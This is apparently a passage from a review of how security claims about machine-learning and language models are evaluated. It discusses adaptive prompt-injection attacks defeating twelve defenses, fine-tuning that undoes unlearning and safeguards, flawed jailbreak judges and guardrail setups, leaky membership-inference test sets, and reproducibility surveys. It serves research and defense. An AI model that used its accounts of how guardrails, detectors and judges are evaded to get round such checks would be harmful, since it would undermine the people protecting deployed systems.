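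The fixed attack was more misleading on some models than on others. Nasr and colleagues mention an attack success rate as low as 1% for Spotlighting, but their detailed results show that this came from a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no defense. Anyone testing a new defense on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate, even if the defense did nothing.

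### How far the numbers go

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each original paper's evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks, attack goals and search methods differ. Attack success rates of 98% for RPO and 96% for MetaSecAlign therefore don't mean that MetaSecAlign is slightly better.

The fixed and adaptive rates also measure different things. The fixed attack gets one text per scenario, while the adaptive search succeeds if any of up to 800 attempts works. The adaptive rate is the right measure for a claim that a defense is secure, but a service operator may also care how many attempts an attacker needs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defense and 46 with PIGuard. In one competition challenge on the same model with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without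 MELON and 0.4% with it. Some of these defenses therefore probably slow attackers down, although the competition figures depend heavily on who took part and what they submitted.

The comparison between people and machines needs similar care, because it sets the combined results of hundreds of people against a single run of the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

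All twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested failed, but this is not a failure rate for the whole field. They left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten prompt-injection defenses, including CaMeL, in *AutoDojo*. They object that the earlier study is hard to reproduce because people often helped to produce its attacks, so they automated theirs. A language model revises an injected text over six rounds, and the only feedback it receives is how often each version succeeded. This raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both figures are far below the 71% measured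 by Nasr and colleagues, whose attack used many more queries and had access to the detector's confidence score. Two members of the AutoDojo team had helped to build PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

CaMeL was the most effective defense overall in these tests, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defense on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict what an agent may do, held up fairly well. ROPE comes largely from the same team as the benchmark, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing. Results also depended on the user's request. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, an injected instruction can look like ordinary content.

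*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% against defenses that had low static rates. However, the static rates cover 420 cases, while the adaptive rates cover a subset of 40 selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for part of the difference.

### Unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning

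When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model and run it without the company's filters. Some developers therefore try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself (unlearning) or to make its safeguards survive further training. Che, Casper and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025).

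Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two defenses against fine-tuning, one of which had been reported to withstand 5,000 steps. Both failed when Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks with different random seeds. For the other defense, the original evaluation had always presented the training data in the same order. Restoring that order reproduced the published figures, but the claim of durability was still wrong.

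In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned their attacks separately for each of 21 open models, five of which had extra defenses. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the attack that worked best against it.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Better attacks alone may not make this literature reliable. Rando and colleagues argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were, and that another decade of work might therefore produce little progress. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote this paper.

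A harmful output is harder to identify than a wrong label because "harmful" has no formal definition. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a model that repeats harmful text the user just supplied has produced a harmful output, but this reveals no interesting weakness. Attackers can do much more to language models than to image classifiers. An attacker who could retrain an image classifier could easily ruin its accuracy, so nobody studied that case. But retraining an open language model is a realistic way to extract harmful information, and the attacker doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

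An attack algorithm needs an objective to maximize, and researchers often settle for a proxy, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. Developers can't easily train against the worst attack if nobody can find it automatically, so they train against known attacks.

Language models usually judge the answers, and they make mistakes. Many count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, which overstates how often attacks succeed. They can also miss the same harmful answers that a defense misses. Suppose a model gives 60 harmful answers to 100 attacks, and the judge recognizes 50 of them. A developer then adds an output filter built on the same model as the judge. The filter blocks those 50 answers, but both the filter and the judge miss the other 10. The measured success rate falls from 50% to zero, while the true rate is 10%.

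An automated attack can exploit a judge's mistakes too. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, the attacking model learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defense. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Most evaluations have few other measures to rely on if the judge is wrong. According to *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak research, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measured attacks by success rate alone.

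Companies also change commercial products without notice. A researcher who repeats an attack a few months later and gets a different result may be testing a different model, or the same model behind a new filter.

Not every area has all of these problems. A prompt injection often has a concrete goal, such as making the agent send a forbidden email, so a program can check whether the attack succeeded. But the range of possible attacks is still unlimited, and the test environments are simulations.

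Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their position. One is that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones, so the added difficulty is a sign of maturity. They agree that researchers could have defined small, artificial problems for language models and mostly chose not to. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model must never give certain answers, whatever the context. They reply that there are countless ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

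Others argue that layers of safeguards, some of them secret, can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but note that secrecy also keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest attackers. GPT-5 Mini is an example, since it resisted every fixed attack but failed in three quarters of scenarios against attacks found by search.

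Their pessimism about principled defenses seems a little too broad for prompt injection. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and restrict what an agent may do with it, so rephrasing the injected text doesn't help the attacker as long as the rules are right. This approach protects only some actions and can make the agent much less useful, but it doesn't depend on recognizing every attack. It is also close to what Rando and colleagues recommend for scientific work, which is studying narrower problems with formal definitions. They still see value in demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is clear, and ask researchers to state in their papers which of these two kinds of work they are doing.

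### A flaw that a stronger attack would not expose

A guardrail is a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main one. When a protected system refuses a request, either the guardrail blocked it or the main model declined it, and papers normally report only the total number of refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two kinds of refusal. Experimenters can do this easily because the guardrail returns a fixed message that a program can count.

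They put a text guardrail called WildGuard in front of two open models and used harmful requests disguised as programming or logic exercises. They also tried putting the request in an image. Each configuration had 100 prompts:

| What the guardrail received | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by main model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
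| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case, the guardrail never read the request. A similar experiment with undisguised requests compared a text-only guardrail with one that can also read images. Of 100 requests sent as images, the text-only guardrail blocked none and the other blocked 99, although the two systems refused 91 and 100 in total.

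The last row of the table can't occur in real use, because a deployed guardrail never receives the original, undisguised request. An experiment can easily produce it by mistake, since test software often stores both versions of the request together and may pass the wrong one to the defense. WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when given the disguised text, but seemed to lower it by 38 to 59 points when given the original.

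The largest gap involved ECSO, a defense for models that accept images. It checks the model's first answer for harm and, if it finds any, has the model answer again from a written description of the image. ECSO does nothing unless there is an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attack success fell by 63 points when ECSO's internal prompts contained the original request, and by a statistically insignificant 3 points when they contained the disguised version. They collected the two results on different days, and their measurements drifted by up to 10 points between collection periods. But when they repeated four configurations within a single period, they still found gaps of 23 to 49 points.

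Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original request would help ECSO mainly by making the harm easier to detect. Tests of the separate steps on two open models contradicted this. Most of the effect came from the final step, in which the model writes its new answer. In that step, the experiment had replaced the disguised attack with a plain harmful request, which the model refused more readily.

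The two versions used the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, and differed only in the text passed to the defense. A stronger attack would not have revealed the mistake, because a guardrail that receives the original request is never tested on the disguised one. The mistake doesn't affect every defense. SemanticSmooth, which protects a model by paraphrasing the input, reduced one attack's success rate from 57% to 2 or 3% with either text.

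The shares show which component refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented, since the main model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. The comparison of the two texts covers only three kinds of defense on two open models, plus ECSO on commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues also examined the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found data formats that make the mistake easy to make, but they found no published result that was inflated by it.

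## Attack claims that did not hold up

Attack claims are easier to support than defense claims, but they can still be wrong. The first refutation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" contained a bug, even though false claims about adversarial images are fairly easy to expose. With language models, a jailbreak's success depends on a judge's verdict, and a common kind of privacy attack succeeds when it correctly sorts texts into two groups the researcher assembled. Mistakes in judging or grouping can make a useless attack look strong.

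### Jailbreaks with useless answers

Yong and colleagues reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Their example showed only the beginning of an answer, which looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The full responses about explosives contained nothing a reader could act on. Several other jailbreaks with high published success rates also did worse than reported.

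Souly and colleagues blamed the habit of counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Their own method, StrongREJECT, has a language model grade each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled from 0 to 1. A vague answer that gets 2 out of 5 on both ratings scores 0.25, while a simple check for refusals would give it full marks.

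To compare scoring methods, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, and took the median rating as correct. The last column shows how well each method ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 is the human order and −1 its exact reverse:

| Scoring method | Average error (scale 0 to 1) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for typical refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
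| Asking a model whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching responses for refusal phrases overstated the jailbreaks' success by almost half the scale and ranked them less accurately than a random ordering would. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so the jailbreaks that best prevent refusals also produce poor answers. They tested this by applying the same jailbreaks to forbidden questions for Dolphin and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Dolphin has no safety training and answers forbidden questions even without a jailbreak. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to lower answer quality.

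The comparison somewhat favors StrongREJECT because its developers designed it to measure how useful an answer is to an attacker, and a method that only looks for refusals was bound to do worse by that standard. But the HarmBench classifier, which other researchers developed at about the same time, agreed with the human ratings almost as well. Rando and colleagues point out that human ratings have limits too, because non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

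The tests also did not show that the models were safe. Only two of the individual jailbreaks tried on GPT-4o had average scores above 0.5, but an attacker who used the best one for each request would have averaged 0.95.

Scoring is still a problem, and judges now both overcount and undercount successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. An attack that succeeded 100 times could therefore be scored as having 6 successes or 65, depending on the judge. The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a rule-based judge put one attack's success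 rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that six common evaluators don't agree on what success means, which is part of the problem.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Records in the training data are called members. For a hospital's model, membership alone could reveal that someone was a patient. With language models, people also want to know whether a company trained on a copyrighted book, or on test questions later used to evaluate its model.

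Most attacks rely on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on. The simplest one computes the model's loss on a text and classifies it as training data if the loss is low. Others focus on the least predictable words or correct for how hard the text is to predict in general.

Researchers measure an attack's success in two ways. The first is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The second is the share of members the attack catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, such as 1%. Guessing catches 1% of members at that 1% limit. The second measure matters more to someone who wants to claim that a model was trained on a specific document.

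In a sound experiment, researchers divide a collection of texts at random, train the model on one half and test whether the attacker can tell the halves apart. This is rarely possible with someone else's language model, so researchers assembled the two groups afterwards, typically using old texts as members (texts the model was trained on) and texts from after the model's training as non-members. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and after the start of 2023. An attack can do well on it by recognizing old texts, even if the model reveals nothing about its training data.

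### Guessing without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to guess membership without using the model at all. For WikiMIA, they first looked only at the dates mentioned in each text. This caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. Blind guessers did better than the best reported attack on all eight test sets they examined, including these:

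| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (older books) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

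Das and colleagues had to rebuild the arXiv and Gutenberg sets, so those comparisons are approximate. The last difference is also tiny, but some cues remain even when the gap is only one month. Papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or the name of a particular conference's template file.

*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) independently reported the same problem. Meeus had helped introduce this way of building test sets and had tried to avoid date cues by choosing old books with similar publication years. A word-count classifier still reached an AUC of 0.997, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text that opens and closes its files. With the first and last tenth of each book removed, the AUC was 0.889. The later uploads had less old-fashioned formatting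 and fewer offensive words. By then, researchers had published at least ten new attacks evaluated on test sets of this type.

A blind guesser is a negative control, an experiment that leaves out the supposed cause so that any effect must come from something else. If a laboratory runs a blood test on plain water and gets a positive result, something is wrong with the test, and a positive result from a patient's blood means little. In membership inference, the model is the only legitimate source of information, so a guesser without access to it should get an AUC of 0.5. In an active test, by contrast, the method should find something.

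Most of the blind guessers learned from labeled examples of members and non-members, an advantage a real attacker might not have. Their success shows that a high score on these test sets is no evidence that a model reveals its training data, but it doesn't prove that the published attacks relied on dates or style. A blind guesser's failure is weaker evidence, because a more sophisticated guesser might find a difference between members and non-members that word counts miss.

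### Results from cleaner tests

When Meeus and colleagues tested nine attacks on a random split, none did significantly better than chance, including five newer attacks that had supposedly improved on the other four. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created a clean split from the shuffled training order of the open Pythia models. It took a copy of each model saved partway through training and used the texts already trained on as members and those still to come as non-members. Blind guessers got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected on a clean split. Six published attacks, tested on five models, also performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

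The attacks may have been too weak, which is also possible when an attack on a defense fails. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried LiRA, a method that needs much more compute. LiRA trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. The attacker can then compare the target model's loss on any text in the pool with the losses of reference models that trained on that text and of those that didn't. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 in most attacks.

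LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699 when the target model was trained once on each text, with a typical amount of training data for its size. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for one model. In one experiment, of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Its verdicts on individual texts were unstable and could change with the random order of the training data.

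The cleanest evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of real text, and matched the documents in each pair for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document of each pair to use for training. They then repeated the second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, replacing a small part of the data with the selected documents. The institute's official model, trained on otherwise identical data in the same order, served as an almost perfect reference.

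An attack using this reference reached an AUC of 0.767 on previously unseen documents inserted once, while attacks without a reference stayed within 0.07 of chance. In this model at least, training had left detectable evidence that the usual attacks mostly missed. But with the perfect reference, the attack still identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Refinements that Banaei and colleagues added after planning the study raised this to 31.4%. No real attacker would have the perfect reference, but a model trained with the same recipe and a different random order worked nearly as well.

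Papers from arXiv that the researchers had not inserted also became easier for the new model to predict, because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This general effect was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a particular paper. Without the held-out paper in each matched pair, someone could easily have mistaken the general effect for evidence of membership. Matched pairs also make it possible to combine weak evidence. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used, at the usual 5% significance level.

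The older test sets remain in use. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) proposed an attack that further trains the target model to reconstruct a text. They reported an AUC of 0.784 on BookMIA, well below the 0.914 that Das and colleagues got without a model. In another test, they again used later arXiv papers as non-members. Some of their other tests are better, including one that splits olympiad mathematics problems at random. The attack may be a real improvement, but the BookMIA result can't show that.

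### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt from their papers

Many attack results do reproduce. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, presented at the ICML conference, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks. One agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original code.

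Fang and colleagues then ran each attack on the model used in its paper. On average, the success rate was only 0.26 percentage points higher than published, because larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The typical difference was about 6 points, and 24 of the 30 attacks came within 10 points. This is good agreement for results that depend on random choices and on commercial models.

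The procedure favored agreement with the published results in one respect. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent could try to repair it, but attacks that exceeded their published rates were not corrected. The repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the overall average would have been one or two points below the published rates instead of slightly above, which is a small difference. The largest excess, 20 points, came partly from more reliable retries, so that rebuilt version was not quite the published attack.

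Access to the original code mattered more. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers reported an average of 77.0%. Someone who works only from a paper and gets a low rate may have missed a detail.

The 30 attacks are not a random sample, because Fang and colleagues considered only papers that used one of two common sets of harmful requests. They tried one representative setting per paper, and success rates varied widely in other settings. When they ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge, one attack succeeded 0% of the time on one model and 100% on another.

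They also kept each paper's original judge where they could. This is the right way to check whether a published number is repeatable, but a judge that counted empty answers as successes would do so again. Rerunning the best WikiMIA attack would likewise produce about 43.2% every time, however little the model revealed. A different scoring method exposed the first error, and a blind guesser exposed the second, but neither could measure how much a model reveals about its training data. To measure that, researchers have to control what goes into the training data, either by assigning real documents at random, as Banaei and colleagues did, or by planting invented records known as canaries.

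## Surveys of the literature and attempts to reproduce it

People who re-evaluate defenses usually choose which ones to attack, so their counts of broken defenses don't give a failure rate for the field. A survey covers a defined set of papers, such as all those on one topic at certain conferences, and its percentages describe that set. Few surveyors attack the defenses, though. Most read the papers or try to run the published code. Depending on how far they go, they learn whether the code runs, whether it gives the published number, or whether that number supports the paper's claim. These questions are easy to confuse, but a paper can pass one check and fail the next.

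### Running the published code

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, collected the machine-learning papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They included any paper that trained a model and reported its performance, so the 744 papers cover machine learning as a security tool as well as attacks and defenses.

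They searched for each paper's code, including on the researchers' own websites, and followed the instructions. If the code didn't run, they spent up to an hour trying to fix it, and they stopped training any model after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 298 with code | Share of all 744 |
|---|---|---|---|
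| Shared code | 298 | 100% | 40% |
| Code ran | About 130 | 44% | About 18% |
| Code gave the published result | 59 | 20% | About 8% |

The detailed counts for the four conferences add up to 302 instead of 298, so these shares may be off by a point or two.

Outside the 20% that matched, only 11 repositories ran and produced a different number from the paper's. Another 66 ran but lacked the files, settings or output needed for a comparison. The code for one paper that claimed a performance gain, for example, printed only "DONE!". Olszewski and colleagues could compare a result with the paper in 70 cases, and 59 (84%) matched.

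More than half of the repositories did not run at all, most often because of outdated or unspecified software packages. Some of this code would probably run with more than an hour of repair work. Rebuilding an experiment from the text alone would often be hard too, since 267 of the 744 papers (36%) did not describe the settings of their models.

Much of the same team later examined four more applied conferences (*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, 2025). Just over a third of the 324 machine-learning papers there had code, and 39% of that code ran. Among all 2,009 papers at these conferences, on any security topic, the share with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from about 1% to 21%. Many conferences now award badges for working code, and researchers have begun testing whether language models can help check it, as in *Supporting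 Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026).

Olszewski and colleagues did not examine whether the code they ran was correct. They point out that if a mistake in the code led to a false claim, anyone who reruns the code will get the same false result.

### A reproducible evaluation with a weak attack

Suppose a paper reports 78% robust accuracy for a classifier that rounds every pixel value before classifying the image. The developers publish the trained model, test images, attack code and random seeds, and they fix the version of every software package. Anyone who runs the evaluation gets 78%, with the same images classified correctly under attack each time. But the attack is ordinary PGD, which is ineffective against rounding, and every rerun repeats this failure. Reproducing the 78% therefore gives almost no information about how robust the defense is.

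Using the original attack, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% robust accuracy reported for thermometer encoding, but a better attack lowered it to 30%. Conversely, a claim can be true even though its code no longer runs, as when a sound defense from 2017 needs a discontinued version of a software library.

In *SoK: Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security*, Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues (2025) distinguish reproduction, which uses the same code and data, from replication, which tests the same hypothesis under changed conditions. They divide an experiment into its problem, domain, method, data and analysis, and record whether a new study kept or changed each part. By this scheme, running a stronger attack on a published model is a replication that changes only the method. They argue that the security community has focused mostly on reproduction.

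In research on backdoor defenses, code sharing is more common than strong testing. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 80% of the papers came with source code, but only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, so at least about a fifth shared code without considering one.

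The survey found that 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker, which doesn't fit its introduction's description of adaptive tests as almost nonexistent. The 58% may still overstate how well defenses were tested, because it counts these papers however weak their attacks were. The tests were often easy in other ways too. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet. None of the five most common test attacks was newer than 2021.

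Abad and colleagues also tested a selection of the defenses, limited to those with working public code, against five attacks on image datasets of increasing difficulty. On MNIST, the best defense kept the attack success rate below 10% and clean accuracy near 99%. On ImageNet, only Metasift did well, reducing the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy.

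These figures are averages over several settings, and a defense that fails on ImageNet may still do what its developers claimed. If they tested it only on small images, their numbers may be right for small images, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the defense works in general.

### Exploits that also "work" on repaired software

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) addresses all three questions for papers in which language models reproduce, exploit or repair known software vulnerabilities. Chen preregistered the study, fixing the success criteria and planned statistics before seeing the results so that nobody could adjust them afterwards.

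Of 104 papers, 59 (57%) had publicly reachable code or data. Chen ran the artifacts from a sample of 18 of these papers. Ten completed the intended workflow as published, one did so after a small repair, and seven failed. The success rate was therefore 61% (11 of 18), but the sample is small, so the true rate among the 59 could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Chen used a single benchmark of 102 cases to check whether successful runs supported the claims. Each case contains code that should trigger one known vulnerability in an old version of a program. A crash or a success message suggests that the code worked, but the program may have crashed for an unrelated reason. Chen therefore ran the same code on a version with the vulnerability repaired, where this signal should disappear. This is a negative control, like the blind guesser in membership inference. Chen reached a verdict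 in 30 cases, and in 20 of them the signal also appeared on the repaired version.

One of these cases concerned a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that an attacker could exploit by sending a malformed message. The benchmark's code crashed OpenSSL as expected, but it also crashed the repaired version. The code called one of the library's functions with an empty value, which can crash any version, instead of sending a malformed message. A comment in the code reads "simulate vulnerability".

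The benchmark's automatic checks also missed real successes. An attack on the logging library Log4j worked, but the script reported a failure because it tested for a file that the attack never created.

Some of the 20 cases may not be errors in the benchmark. For some, the outdated package sources that Chen used contained no repair, so the supposedly repaired software may still have been vulnerable. Chen describes the results as exploratory, and one benchmark can't represent the other papers. The OpenSSL case is still convincing because the reason for the crash is visible in the code.

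### Looking for common mistakes

Rerunning code on repaired software gives a fairly clear answer, but for most papers an expert reader has to decide whether the numbers support the claim. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for surveys based on expert reading in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They examined 30 papers that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware or network intrusions, and looked for ten "pitfalls", meaning common mistakes in data, design or evaluation. Two reviewers read each paper.

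Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, typically because the researchers had not considered attacks on the learned system itself. The papers discussed only 22% of their pitfalls.

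An experiment with Android apps shows how sampling bias can inflate detection rates. Researchers often combine harmless apps from Google Play with malware mostly from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known detector, DREBIN, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector caught only 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of the Google Play store, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

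Accuracy barely reflected the problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless. Arp and colleagues were able to reproduce the detectors they examined, and they praised the original researchers for that.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, carried out a similar survey for language models. They searched eight leading security and software-engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and found 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the work. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the researchers who wrote the papers had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls. Six of the nine were:

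| Pitfall | Fully or partly present | Likely present | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not identified precisely | 62 papers | 0 | 0 |
| Findings extended to untested models | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| Test data available during training | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Input too long for the model and cut off | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Prompt unsuitable or never varied | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Labels from a language model, unchecked | 14 | 1 | 9 |

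Security results can depend heavily on the exact version of a model. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 kinds of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. Readers of a paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" can't know which rate to expect. For the open model CodeLlama, the rate rose from 18% to 70% when Evertz and colleagues used a heavily compressed copy.

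They also measured the effect of leaked test data. They fine-tuned a model to recognize vulnerable code on each of three datasets, then repeated the training with part of the test set mixed into the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of alarms that are correct. The score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

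It is harder to establish whether this leakage happens in practice. Evertz and colleagues gave seven existing models the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of the datasets, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, which they take as strong evidence against leakage in this case. But a failed extraction, like a failed attack, may only mean that the method was too weak. They also fine-tuned one of the models on 1,000 complete descriptions, and it still reproduced none of the originals. If the descriptions they tested were among those 1,000, the method failed to extract text that the model had been trained on.

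### What counts as a pitfall

The finding that every paper had at least one pitfall is less serious than it sounds. In the survey by Evertz and colleagues, 62 of the 72 papers did not identify a model precisely enough, which alone counts as a pitfall. This makes an experiment hard to repeat, but the experiment's conclusion may still be right. A long list of pitfalls also makes such a finding likely. If nine unrelated pitfalls each affected a quarter of all papers, about 92% of papers would have at least one.

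The share of pitfalls discussed also depends on which pitfalls are listed. No paper discussed its imprecise model names, and leaving out that pitfall would raise the share from 15.7% to about 21%, close to the 22% in the older survey. Some pitfalls are unavoidable. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't rule out that the data included their test questions. Evertz and colleagues therefore marked leakage as "likely" in 27 papers, based on circumstances such as test data having been online before the model's training ended. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that the results were inflated.

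Neither survey gives the share of papers with wrong conclusions. Estimating that share would require repeating the experiments without the flaws, which both teams did for only a few examples. Arp and colleagues also chose their 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random, so their percentages are not estimates for the whole field.

Reviewers don't always find the same pitfalls. Both teams measured how well their reviewers agreed before they discussed their differences, on scales where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Arp and colleagues got 0.83. Evertz and colleagues averaged 0.55, which is only moderate, but they used a different measure, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The reviewers settled nearly all their disagreements through discussion, but another group might have settled some of them differently.

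Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers. Of the 135 they contacted, 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. On average, the respondents agreed with 63% of the findings. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they reported an average of 2.8 pitfalls. They had an interest in defending their work, but they also knew details of their experiments that the reviewers could not get from the papers.

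## Checklists and warning signs of a failed evaluation

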